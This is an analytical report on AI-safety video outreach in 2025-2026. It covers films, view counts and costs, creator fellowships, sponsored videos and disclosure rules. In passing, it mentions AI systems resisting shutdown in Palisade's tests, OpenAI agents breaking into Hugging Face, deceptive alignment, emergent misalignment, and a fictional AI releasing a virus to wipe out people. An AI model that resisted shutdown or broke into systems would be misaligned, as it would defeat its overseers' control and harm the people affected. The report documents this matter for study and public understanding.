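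Messinger had seen the book as an opportunity before it came out, and in forum comments she had advised other organizations to prepare web pages for readers who had just finished it and wanted to know what to do. The team built such a page for the film, with separate paths for visitors who wanted more background, new skills or a list of opportunities. The team admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer in its earlier films. One forum member still wanted suggestions for people who hoped to help without working in AI safety, such as where to donate.

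The film had passed a million views by May 2026. Reactions on the Effective Altruism Forum were warm, but two members questioned its clarity. One thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on anyone. The other did not understand how releasing a virus held back Sable's competitors, why the virus stopped at 10%, or why Sable later wiped people out. This second complaint is serious because the film was meant to explain an argument, and forum members know the subject far better than most of YouTube's audience. If one of them couldn't follow it, many other viewers probably couldn't either.

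### Was the first film an exception?

The films are easiest to compare over their first two to three months, since older films have had more time to collect views.

| Film | Release | Views in the first two to three months | Views by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 9 July 2025 | about 6 million | over 10 million |
| MechaHitler | around 3 October 2025 | 2.7 million | over 3 million |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | 10 March 2026 | over 1 million | over 1 million |

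Neither of the later films reached half of the first film's early view total, and the first stayed popular for longer. Between the release of the second film and late December, the first gained 2.9 million views and the second 2.7 million. Each film drew a smaller audience than the one before, even though the channel had more subscribers. This fits Messinger's impression that subscriber count matters little on YouTube.

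All three of the channel's films passed a million views, far more than the team had expected for the first, so one lucky hit doesn't explain the channel's success. Production quality, storytelling, Floyd's presenting and careful packaging probably all helped, but all three films had them, so comparing the films can't show which ones mattered. Their subjects differed, which probably explains much of the difference in views.

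A donor considering a fourth film should therefore expect roughly one to three million views rather than ten million. If the film matched the second one's cost and minutes watched per view, a million views would mean a cost of about $1.12 per hour watched. That is ten times the first film's cost per hour but still well below the roughly $7.50 it costs to get an hour of attention through YouTube ads. The third film may have cost more than the second, because the team spent much longer on it.

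Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, hopes to replicate the success of AI in Context with long videos on a less frightening subject than extinction. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* calls the plan a speculative bet.

### Waiting for scripts

Writing was the main reason the team could not make films quickly. The team usually rests for a week or two after a launch, spends another week or two on ideas, and then writes for about four weeks. The ideas come from a running document with dozens of possible topics. For the best ones, the team drafts titles, openings and the main turns of the story before choosing one. It looks for stories it can attach technical points to, rather than starting from something it wants to explain.

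A script then needs research, a strong opening, a structure, an emotional arc and a clear idea of what viewers should take away. Messinger doubted that shorter films would be much less work, because most of the effort goes into finding a story, and a story has a natural length. The team tried allowing much more time to write the third film. It also skipped a release at the end of 2025 because of the holidays, and five months passed between the second film and the third.

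Half a year for a film was slower than Messinger wanted. In December 2025 she had written that, given how soon advanced AI might arrive, averaging more than three months per film seemed bad to her. She was also unsure whether the team should aim for one video a week. In October 2026 she wrote, in a personal capacity, that she and everyone else might die because people don't have control of AI, "potentially very very soon".

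The team tried to solve the problem by adding writers. In March 2026 it planned for Floyd, Brooks and an outside scriptwriter to each work on a script at the same time. That spring it also looked for people to help Floyd. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for a full-time "operational partner", describes the number of excellent scripts as still the team's main bottleneck, and Floyd as working best with someone next to him who knows the subject and can react to the draft. The partner would look for places where a viewer might click away, rewrite sections and draft new ones when he was stuck, and ask him questions such as "Are you avoiding any part of the writing?" The salary was $125,000 to $145,000.

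80,000 Hours offered two part-time contracts. One was for a writing partner at $30 to $60 an hour (80,000 Hours, *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team*, 2026). The other was for an assistant to take over Floyd's messages and logistics at $40 to $80 an hour (80,000 Hours, 2026). Several people writing at once could produce more films, but the advertisements suggest that the team still depended heavily on Floyd, who wrote, did research, contacted interviewees, worked on titles and appeared on camera.

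### Dozens of thumbnails

80,000 Hours makes dozens of thumbnails for each film, most of them after launch. At least two of the three films ended up with a winning thumbnail made after release day, because the team finds it hard to predict what people will click on. It once tested thumbnails in paid ads before a launch, but the results did not match what happened later.

On launch day, the team gives YouTube a few thumbnails to compare, and someone watches the results almost continuously for the first few days. A test takes about six hours at the channel's usual number of views. The results often change considerably between the third and sixth hours, then settle. If one thumbnail does well, the designers make more like it. If none does, they try something very different. They usually change the title separately so they can tell which change made the difference. When views are low, they sometimes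 pause testing and leave the best thumbnail up to give YouTube's software time to find an audience.

Large text worked well, and graphs did surprisingly well. Showing Floyd's face helped only sometimes, as did quoting an enthusiastic viewer comment, a trick the team had seen on the science channel Veritasium. Dramatic wording such as "dark reign" did not reliably beat plainer titles. The team tested so many versions, with only a few hours per test, that some must have won by chance, especially since it drops a thumbnail early if it is clearly failing. The lessons also come from only three films. Continued testing is probably more useful to other channels than these particular results.

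### Staff and plans in 2026

By spring 2026 the video team had four full-time members: Messinger, Floyd, Brooks and Sage Bergerson, who ran operations. It had also contracted another editor and animator. The channel had won a Webby, an award for online media, in the public vote for documentary storytelling. In May the team advertised for a senior operations manager in another *Open position* (2026), at $109,000 to $196,000 depending on location. Hiring both the manager and Floyd's partner would add $234,000 to $341,000 a year before benefits, about as much as the direct costs of four to six films.

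The new manager would help start a second channel, set up a Discord server or a similar community for viewers, and bring the films to Chinese platforms such as Bilibili and WeChat. The previous autumn, the team had imagined more personal videos with less editing for the second channel, but it now wanted to base the channel on the kind of films it already made. In weeks when Floyd needed less help, his partner would work on translating the films and on viewer research. The research might help the team learn how much impact its films have, which Messinger called its biggest question.

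80,000 Hours as a whole was growing too. It had reached 50 staff around the start of the year, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, and about 20 more people joined in the first half of 2026. In its next update, 80,000 Hours said it would use the new staff partly to release much more content, faster, and to try new formats.

A fourth AI in Context film was in production in May, with Brooks as creative lead. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) has no post about it from late September to the end of November, though the team may have released it without one. If it was still unfinished in December, the channel had gone nine months without a new long film.

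Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours responded to the news in simpler videos under its own name. It released a series of monologues after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and one became its most popular so far. Between late September and mid-November, Luisa Rodriguez, who had narrated the 2024 AI explainer, presented at least three videos, on how AI cyberattacks might lead to human extinction, how Chinese companies get American chips, and what outside investigators had found at Anthropic. The last two came out within two days of each other.

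## Experienced video makers, grants and training programs, late 2025 to 2026

For AI in Context, good scripts were scarcer than money. Jeffrey Ladish also saw a shortage of people who could explain AI risk to the public. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, the nonprofit that ran the shutdown tests with o3. A couple of years later, he decided that the field had plenty of research on how AI could evade human control but lacked people to explain it, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026. From late 2025 on, safety organizations and donors looked for such people. Some hired from big science channels, while others paid creators new to the subject to come to California and learn about it.

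### From Veritasium to Palisade

Palisade hired Petr Lebedev, who has a PhD in physics and used to write for Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. He was leading Palisade's science communication by February 2026, when he appeared on the podcast Shirtloads of Science (2026). Later that month, Palisade released his long video *No One Understands Why AI Works*. According to *New video from Palisade Research* (peterbarnett, 2026), the video's main goal was to explain what people in AI safety mean when they say that AIs are grown rather than programmed. Lebedev told the history of AI, gave more background than most AI safety videos do, and tried to keep the video from feeling like one of them.

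Lebedev says that a Palisade video with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, reached 800,000 views. This is probably the same video, since it is the only Palisade video he links to when he describes his work there. If so, it got those views in about four months. Palisade, a research nonprofit with one experienced writer, came fairly close to matching AI in Context, the best-known channel in the field, whose third film came out less than three weeks later and had passed a million views by May.

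### SciencePetr

In 2026 Lebedev started his own channel, SciencePetr. According to his appeal on Manifund, which was open for donations in June, the channel gained about 40,000 subscribers within a few months. Species had 73,400 after at least eight months and 15 videos. By the time of the appeal, Lebedev had covered an experimental store run by the startup Andon Labs, people's habit of letting machines think for them, and Anthropic's Mythos model, and he was working on two videos with Yoshua Bengio.

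He wants SciencePetr to be the "Veritasium for AI safety". His editors and animators, who have also worked for Veritasium, are contractors, but some work nearly full-time, which he says gets expensive very fast. With more money, he would hire a full-time writer and someone to run operations, and perhaps start a podcast.

Lebedev compares explaining AI risk to telling someone in 1942 about a secret laboratory that is going to split the atom, when that person doesn't know what an atom is. People now hear about deceptive alignment (an AI pretending to share its developers' goals) before they know what a neural network is. He thinks AI is harder to explain because Hiroshima proved the atomic bomb's power, but there may be no such proof of AI risk until it is too late. Experts also disagree in public, the technology improves while he is explaining it, and most people know it as a fun consumer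 product.

80,000 Hours had considered much the same problem and chose stories because it thought explainers worked best on viewers who already trusted their makers. Lebedev is betting that a good explanation can earn that trust. He wants viewers to vote, march or change careers afterward. It is not yet clear whether science explainers lead people to do any of this, and so far he has reported only views and subscribers.

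He had received $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $120,000 from BlueDot Impact, which runs beginners' courses on AI safety. The BlueDot money pays for three videos promoting its courses, or $40,000 per video. He plans 12 to 18 videos a year, which at that rate would cost $480,000 to $720,000, three to five times what he had raised. He could probably make some for less, since a commission has to cover his own time and perhaps a margin. Spartz spent only about $6,700 per video in direct costs, though he didn't employ a team of Veritasium animators.

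The schedule also looks ambitious because 12 to 18 videos a year means finishing one every three or four weeks. When Lebedev posted the appeal, he was already working on a video about METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It came out about two months after the first supporters commented on the appeal, and by then it also covered several other tests of AI models. He may have released other videos in between.

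### Why the channel might stall

Lebedev thinks that if SciencePetr fails, the most likely reason is that its distribution "stays stuck". He writes that his videos reach existing subscribers but don't get into YouTube's suggestions for other people. He says this is a known problem and isn't about the videos' quality.

This is only partly convincing. A new channel can't gain 40,000 subscribers in a few months without reaching strangers, so YouTube must have suggested some of his videos or people must have found them through recommendations elsewhere. If subscribers like a video and strangers ignore it, the subject, title or thumbnail probably appeals mostly to people already interested in AI, and an animator from Veritasium can't do much about that. Lebedev does say he finds titles and thumbnails hard, as 80,000 Hours did.

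He also worries that chasing reach to fix the problem could strip the channel of the seriousness that attracted donors, though he says donations help him resist that temptation. His other worry is that he is the bottleneck in what is mostly a one-person operation, much as Floyd was at AI in Context. If the channel fails, he expects it to end up small but respected, and he sees little harm beyond the lost time and money.

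### Grants, pledges and commissions

Lebedev used all three of the usual ways to pay for such videos in 2026, and each puts different demands on a maker.

The Future of Life Institute launched a grant program in 2025. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute looks for creators who already have a following or a compelling idea for reaching new audiences. It is especially eager to fund people who will keep covering AI safety in their regular output. They don't have to work on YouTube. The institute's examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter on research papers, and a short series about jobs on an existing education channel. Grantees must disclose the support in a way that suits the platform.

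In September 2026 the institute also said which subjects it would prioritize: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and how people could lose control of it. Creators can still choose their format and tone, but those who think these fears are exaggerated have little chance of a grant. The institute also warned that it was taking longer than usual to review applications.

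The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the program had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. Nine months of spending at that rate would average $30,000 per project, so Lebedev's $35,000 may be fairly typical. That sum would cover the direct costs of about five Species videos, but less than a fifth of the full cost of AI in Context's second film.

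On Manifund, a maker posts a proposal with a funding goal and a minimum amount, and anyone can pledge money. If pledges fall short of the minimum, or Manifund doesn't approve the project, donors get their money back. No single funder sets the subjects, but the maker has to persuade donors one at a time, and those donors mostly know the field already. Raising money this way can be slow, as it was for Trazzi's documentary. Supporters who comment on a proposal often know the applicant, too. One person who vouched for Lebedev runs a fellowship where Lebedev had been a mentor.

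In a commission such as BlueDot's, the funder pays for particular videos with a specific goal. BlueDot wants students, so it is better placed than most donors to check whether the videos worked. Suppose, as a guess, that one viewer in a thousand enrolls. If a $40,000 video reaches 40,000 people, about as many as SciencePetr has subscribers, each new student costs $1,000. If it reaches 800,000, as the Hinton video did, each costs $50. BlueDot could work out the actual enrollment rate from its own records if it asks applicants how they heard about the course.

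The price is also close to what a sponsor would pay for a spot in a video with a million views, which Spartz estimated at $30,000 to $70,000. BlueDot was therefore either paying a channel with 40,000 subscribers as if it expected a large hit, or paying partly to help an unusually skilled maker get established.

### The Frame Fellowship

The shortage of makers also led Akshyae Singh to start a training program. He had recently finished college in Los Angeles when he read *AI 2027*, turned down a consulting job and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he ran events and campaigns for creators with groups such as the Center for AI Safety. By his count, one campaign with five creators got more than 2.5 million views. This work led him to think that the field had too few people who could build an audience, and in the autumn of 2025 he and Austin Chen started what became the Frame Fellowship.

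Mox had first proposed a paid three-month program for twenty people, to find "America's Next Top AI Safety Communicator". The proposed models for them were Dwarkesh Patel, Rob Miles, AI in Context and the written scenario *AI 2027*. Frame opened in January 2026 as a smaller program, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. They spent eight weeks in San Francisco and got offices, a studio and sessions with established makers including Miles and Spartz.

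*The Frame Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, advertised the program as "fully funded", with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. But its text was generated by AI and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. At least one fellow, Sixsmith, had to look for money. In *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*, he asked Manifund's donors for up to $12,500 to cover his flights from the Netherlands, rent, food and local transport. With 19 days left, he had raised nothing. He had also applied to three other funders, including the Future of Life Institute, which had given his long video about the race to AGI the grand prize in a contest. Frame may have paid expenses only after fellows incurred them, since reimbursements were among the tasks that took its organizers longer than planned.

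Frame required fellows to devote 60% of their posts to AI's impact on society, which included workplace automation as well as catastrophe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, had found that existential risk worried the public less than any other AI concern it asked about, including job losses. A creator who started with jobs could therefore talk about something viewers already cared about. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born creator who calls herself JatGPT on TikTok, started with jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she doubted that they would otherwise hear from anyone in AI safety.

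Most of the fellows were new to the field's vocabulary, which may have been an advantage. At Frame's closing event in Berkeley, Ladish told them that nobody outside the field understands terms such as "mesa-optimizers" (systems that develop their own goals during training). He had practiced on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that they asked to hear more when he said "I think we might all die."

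### What the first group achieved

Frame says that its first group made more than 260 pieces of content, which got an estimated 7 million views. That is about 24 pieces and 640,000 views per fellow, or 27,000 views per piece. Lebedev's Hinton video alone got more views than the average fellow did in eight weeks. The comparison is unfair to the fellows because they were starting out and he had years of practice. But counting views also favors them, because a view of a short clip usually lasts only seconds.

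Frame also says that many fellows' audiences grew two- to twelvefold. A creator with 1,000 followers who grows twelvefold gains 11,000, while AI in Context gained 197,000 subscribers from one film. Frame accepted 7% of its applicants, probably the ones most likely to grow anyway. A better test would compare the fellows' growth with that of the roughly 140 applicants Frame turned down, or at least those who nearly got in, over the same eight weeks.

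The cost is also uncertain. If Sixsmith's $12,500 is typical of a fellow's travel and living costs, the total for all 11 would be about $137,500, or 51 views per dollar. Frame's true figure must be lower, because this estimate leaves out staff, studios and production. By December 2025, AI in Context's first film had 56 views per dollar at full cost, and those views averaged nine and a half minutes. But Frame was paying to train people who may go on making videos for years, rather than paying for specific films.

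Frame's most encouraging result is that 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later got funding or contracts. The organizations that paid them included the Future of Life Institute, BlueDot, Seismic and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Singh also lists ControlAI and Seismic as Frame's partners, so the result shows that organizations close to the program wanted to hire its graduates. It is weaker evidence that the public wanted to watch them. Besides making clips, some fellows organized protests or built tools for contacting politicians.

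The fellows consistently said that eight weeks was too short. The organizers decided to give the next group more time and clearer weekly deadlines. They also wanted mentors to stay with particular creators, because most mentors in the first group had given only one session. They concluded that they should focus on what fellows put in, such as the number of videos and experiments, and expect audience growth to come later. This makes sense for beginners, who can control how many videos they make but not how widely YouTube recommends them. But a funder who judges a program only by the number of videos won't know whether people are watching them.

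### Plz Don't Kill Us

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, for a month-long program called Plz Don't Kill Us. Aella, a writer, sex worker and amateur data scientist, organized it with Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the book behind AI in Context's third film, paid part of the cost. Fellows lived there for free and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*, received a $2,000 stipend.

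Each fellow had to post one vertical video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anybody who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. If nobody had left, the group would have made about 1,800 videos. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, a video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". The organizers tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI.

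The application ended with a mandatory question about sex with a cow. According to keltan, an organizer who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the question let people filter themselves out. Some people who worry about AI risk begged the organizers to remove it. It probably kept out applicants who would have disliked the house, but it must also have put off some creators with the kind of mainstream audience the program wanted.

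| | Frame, first group | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 11 | nearly 60 |
| Length | eight weeks | one month |
| Required subject | AI's impact on society, in 60% of posts | none |
| Output | over 260 pieces, about three per fellow each week | one video per fellow each day, at most about 1,800 |
| Reported reach | over 7 million views, estimated | no full review when the program ended |

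Keltan hoped the program would get more views per dollar than advertising. At 3 cents per 15-second view on YouTube, the roughly $120,000 in stipends would have bought 4 million ad views. A single TikTok by one fellow, the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, drew more than 6 million. But the stipends were a small part of the program's cost. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, called it "another multi-million-dollar thing". If that meant $2 million, which is only a guess, the program would have needed about 67 million views to match the ads.

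NessAiver's video also shows why a total would be hard to interpret. He corrected misinformation about how much water data centers use, so his viewers learned that one common complaint about AI was wrong. Other fellows had hits unrelated to AI, including a clip about a best friend and one in which a man tries to make salt from his tears. The organizers could fairly count these as practice or audience building, but a donor who wanted people to hear about AI risk couldn't count the views.

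Avalon Warren came closer to what they had hoped for. She has more than 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. By the end of the program she had posted about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Like NessAiver, she arrived with experience. Most of the fellows never had a viral video. Keltan later thought the program had mainly helped by finding valuable people nobody had noticed and getting them to work on AI risk. The early results fit this modest claim better than the idea that the program turns beginners into stars.

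### Two ideas of how creators gain influence

Frame wants its fellows to become known for talking about AI. The 60% rule gets them to cover the subject often, mentors correct their mistakes, and contact with safety organizations gives them material and potential funders. A viewer who comes to such a channel for news about jobs may stay to hear about larger risks. The fellows' path resembles Miles's, though he never had a fellowship.

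The organizers of Plz Don't Kill Us expect creators' influence to come from their relationships with their audiences, whatever they usually post about. Fans who have followed somebody for years for her makeup or jokes may listen when she says that something about AI scares her. Tyler Alterman, a fellow who used to work full-time in effective altruism, warned against turning such a creator into a "cause zombie". He thought Ariana Grande would alienate many of her fans if she joined the program and started posting about AI safety. The organizers also want to get to know celebrities before they need their help. Keltan told Transformer that the organizers could call on creators they had helped if they ever needed to.

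Both ideas are plausible, and they suit different people. Frame's approach seems better for somebody without an audience, who needs a subject to become known for. The other takes very little effort for somebody who already has an audience. But a creator with a million fans can lose their trust by using it to promote a cause, and nobody has yet shown how often a creator could mention AI before that happened.

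CJ the X doubted that the program could reach people who didn't already agree with its founders. The fellows had varied political backgrounds, and the organizers avoided political arguments other than the need to regulate AI development. CJ thought this left them with no moral argument that could move people, such as the left's anger at billionaires or the right's concern for the family. Many people who dislike AI are angry at technology companies for changing their lives without asking, and CJ said these people see the AI safety community, which uses AI constantly, as part of the same crowd. One fellow, an opera singer named Becca, went to a protest against the AI race that July and felt the same "ick" her friends feel when somebody brings up AI.

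Although fellows could post about anything, their videos also showed less variety of opinion than the organizers said they wanted. Fernandez would have encouraged fellows to argue against taking extinction seriously if they felt that way, but the reporter from Transformer watched hundreds of the program's videos and never saw one that did. Fernandez had remarked that anyone who doesn't try very hard to avoid running an "indoctrination camp" will end up running one by accident. The fellows lived for a month with people they liked and admired, most of whom shared one view of AI, and no rule about content could have changed that. Some may also have applied because they already agreed.

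### Reach against accuracy

In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez (2026) admits that the program's videos would be less careful, on average, than those from established AI safety organizations. He has worried about AI since about 2011. He thinks people who spread alarm have a special duty to be reasonable, because past moral panics were mostly mistaken and the people behind them felt just as sure. He still wanted to go ahead because he thinks companies are gambling with everyone's lives and people ought to know.

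He pictures every possible video as a point on a graph, with reach on one axis and honesty and care on the other. A maker who is already doing the best possible job can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. He places Miles and AI in Context in the middle of this range, and his impression is that they still reach mostly men in their late twenties and early thirties with technical backgrounds. He thinks the best mix is very unlikely to be all care and no reach, and that people who object to the program should therefore say where on the graph they would rather be.

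That is a fair demand, but the graph can't settle much. How much extra reach would justify a given loss of care depends on how much harm careless videos do, and he and his critics disagree about that. He should push for reach if a careless video only wastes a viewer's time, but a small loss of care could do a lot of harm if careless videos make people dismiss the next careful one.

Fernandez acknowledges this objection. He writes that skeptics judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, because they have no time to look for the best one, so making more but worse arguments can set a cause back. He accepts this reasoning but discounts it as too clever to outweigh the simple case for telling more people. This is the weakest part of his essay, because the objection isn't especially clever. Most people have written off a cause after meeting a few of its sillier supporters. The objection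 also applies more to 60 people posting every day than to a team that spends eleven weeks on one film.

He draws a better distinction about presentation. People prefer to watch attractive presenters and are also more likely to believe them. Fernandez doesn't mind using good looks, or anything else, to get people to hear an argument, but thinks makers shouldn't use them to make it more convincing. The distinction would also apply to Spartz's titles or the cinematic look of AI in Context's films. It is hard to follow in practice, because a presenter whose looks get a viewer to click is still on screen during the argument.

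Fernandez nearly abandoned the program in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a few days before applications were due to open. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack page under the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fernandez condemned the attack, thought for eight hours about whether to go on, and decided to run the program once and see how it went. He said its conduct policy would ban misleading videos and incitement to violence. If a fellow was careless with facts, he planned to explain the mistake, more than once if necessary, and eventually to disown the fellow if such mistakes continued. He expected the most trouble when he thought a video was making people's thinking worse but couldn't prove it.

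### Professionals in the second Frame group

Frame's second group of 14 fellows was to work in San Francisco for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, close to the three months Mox had first wanted. Many were well into careers in media, including an advertising director who had won two Cannes Lions, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, a former CNBC correspondent, and an investigative reporter whose work had appeared in The New York Times and on PBS. The founder of EO, a media company with more than a million YouTube subscribers, planned a series of interviews with AI safety researchers.

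The program also accepted less experienced video makers. One fellow was leaving a software engineering job at Oracle to make technical explainers in the style of 3Blue1Brown, a popular math channel. Another, who had a PhD in AI from University College London, had already made a video that had some success. It covered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave at one narrow task makes it misbehave at others.

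Frame had also created a track that places fellows inside organizations, and six of the 14 were to work this way. The investigative reporter went to The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, and the former CNBC correspondent went to Andon Labs to start a series about its experiments. Others joined the Center for AI Safety and MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The Center was also recruiting creators with large audiences, such as Kyle Hill, for a campaign it supported that October.

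Unlike an independent maker, a reporter on a placement doesn't need to look for stories, because The Midas Project has a supply of them. The Midas Project, in turn, doesn't need to learn how to make videos. Palisade and Lebedev had divided the work the same way. But viewers who subscribe to an organization's channel stay with it when the maker leaves, so Lebedev had to build a new audience when he started SciencePetr. An organization that loses its video maker after ten weeks still has an audience but has nobody to make the next video.

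## Sponsored videos and the dispute over paid messages, 2025 to 2026

ControlAI, the British campaign group, avoided both problems by paying people who already had an audience and knew how to make videos. One video it paid a creator to make in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total.

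Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap with the public" and thinks creators can help close it because so many people now get their information from them. Reaching the public through creators was a change of strategy for the wealthy technology donors behind AI safety, who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on getting elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

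Safety groups mostly approached science educators and people who already posted about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. The resulting videos vary in tone. One ControlAI collaboration is called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, but other videos that safety groups supported explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly, without predicting a catastrophe.

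The Philadelphia Inquirer gives no prices. At the rates Spartz estimated for sponsorships, the SciShow episode might have cost $54,000 to $126,000, or more if ControlAI paid for the whole episode rather than a segment. That range works out to 14 to 33 views per dollar. AI in Context got 56 views per dollar with its first film and about 16 with its second, so sponsorship probably isn't a bargain. But a sponsor can check a channel's usual audience size before paying, while AI in Context had to spend its money before knowing whether anyone would watch.

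### A SciShow episode as an advertisement

Hank Green presented the SciShow episode, which was almost certainly *We've Lost Control of AI*. He warned of catastrophe and cited the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. Its signatories call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. At the end, Green recommended ControlAI, and the video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for the group's tools for contacting politicians.

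*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), published on fromjason.xyz, attacked the episode at length. Its best point is that ControlAI had paid for a video about its own cause, which left viewers no separate advertisement to skip: "The video itself is the advertisement." Sponsors usually pay for a short break in a video whose subject the channel chose, and viewers can skip the break and still trust the rest. This difference is a good reason to check a video like ControlAI's more carefully, but it doesn't show that anything in the video was false.

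The essayist also noticed that Green read out the Statement on AI Risk almost word for word but left out "extinction". The word was also missing from the video's description, but it appeared three times on the ControlAI page the description linked to. The essayist wondered whether Green was embarrassed, or wanted people just worried enough to click. Green may have left the word out simply because he didn't believe it. In a later statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he wrote that he takes many views of AI seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

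If so, Green had some control over the script, because extinction is the danger ControlAI most wants people to hear about. It would also mean that viewers who followed his recommendation joined a campaign against a danger he doubted.

One of the essayist's factual criticisms is wrong. Green had said the statement's signatories included Nobel Prize winners, and the essayist replied that the laureates had signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

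The essayist treats the SciShow episode and Green's hour-long interview with Nate Soares as parts of one promotion. Green says nobody sponsored the interview, which was on his personal channel, where he also interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders and critics of the AI companies' hype. He wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions. People who watch several of his videos on both channels will hear them, but YouTube recommends videos one at a time, and many people probably saw only the SciShow episode, which ControlAI paid for.

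### Offers that creators turned down

Carl Brown, who runs the programming channel Internet of Bugs, said ControlAI had contacted him about a collaboration. After looking into the organization, he said it seemed to be "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry". Brown knew about the contact first-hand, but his description of ControlAI was an interpretation of what he had read.

The dispute became more prominent in September 2026. In a video on September 5, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said she had declined an offer of money to present AI as an existential threat. The offer included sentences and references for her to use. Ben Awad and the House of El channel reported similar offers. Three such accounts make it unlikely that one creator misunderstood an email.

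Sponsors of ordinary products also send creators talking points. When a presenter praises a mattress in an ad break, most viewers assume the company wrote the praise. Hossenfelder's viewers come to her for a physicist's judgment of scientific claims, so if she had used a sponsor's sentences, they would have taken them for her own conclusions. Sending references is easier to justify because the presenter can read them and disagree, although the sponsor can still choose which studies to send.

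Whether a sponsor insists on its wording or offers it as a starting point matters a great deal. Creators who decline an offer can describe what the sponsor first proposed, but they can't show what it would have accepted after negotiation, or what creators who said yes had to say. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that someone offered money together with wording, but much weaker evidence that the sponsored videos already on YouTube recited that wording. Green's missing word suggests that at least one of them didn't. A sponsor could settle most of this by publishing its standard contract, including the terms on who has the final say over the script and whether a creator who changes it still gets paid.

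The accounts are also no reason to assume that everyone who warns about AI has been paid to. Green interviewed Soares without a sponsor, and Rob Miles was explaining the same dangers years before most of this funding began.

### What creators have to disclose

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices. Under its Endorsement Guides, people who endorse a product should disclose any connection to the seller that viewers wouldn't expect and that might change how much they trust the endorsement. These connections include payment, free products, jobs and family ties. Disclosures should be hard to miss. For a video, the FTC wants them in the video itself, because many viewers never open the description. The guides aren't law, but they explain how the FTC decides whether a missing disclosure is deceptive.

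These rules were written for people who sell things, and it is much less clear how far they cover ControlAI's requests that viewers contact politicians. Federal election law is mostly about candidates, so it doesn't clearly apply either. A nonprofit that pays for a video on AI policy may therefore have a weaker legal duty to make sure viewers know it paid than a company that pays for a video promoting a product.

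YouTube requires creators to tick a box when a video contains paid promotion, whether or not anything is for sale. YouTube then removes the video from its app for children and may replace ads that conflict with the sponsor. YouTube's *A new, optional feature for paid promotion disclosure* also introduced a short text label for viewers. The box and the label show whether somebody paid, but not who wrote the script, which was the more troubling part of Hossenfelder's account.

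Many creators ignore such rules. Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler studied more than 100 million Twitter posts about 268 brands from 2014 to 2021 and estimated that 95% of sponsored posts were undisclosed, according to ScienceBlog's *95% of sponsored influencer posts on X/Twitter were not disclosed*. That share fell only slightly over the period, even though regulation became stricter. Many people in an online survey couldn't recognize the undisclosed advertisements. The researchers had to infer from the text which undisclosed posts were sponsored, and they studied brands on Twitter rather than causes on YouTube. Still, their findings suggest that a video without a label may be sponsored.

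### Team Human

The Center for AI Safety backed Team Human, a campaign that started on 3 October 2026, a month after Hossenfelder's video. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz of Species founded it, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). The campaign states that creators weren't paid to join, but that the Center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators must label.

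This answers the suspicion that the creators sold their signatures. But a creator who already earns money from the Center for videos has a reason to join its campaign even if nobody pays for the signature. Viewers would need to know which of the creators also had sponsorships, and they can't learn that from a label on a different video.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, more than 60 creators led the campaign, and many made videos about why they had joined. The Center for AI Safety named Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill and Species as examples in a press release, but did not mention that the man behind Species also co-founded Team Human. His role as a founder makes his participation less of an endorsement than Nikole's or Hill's.

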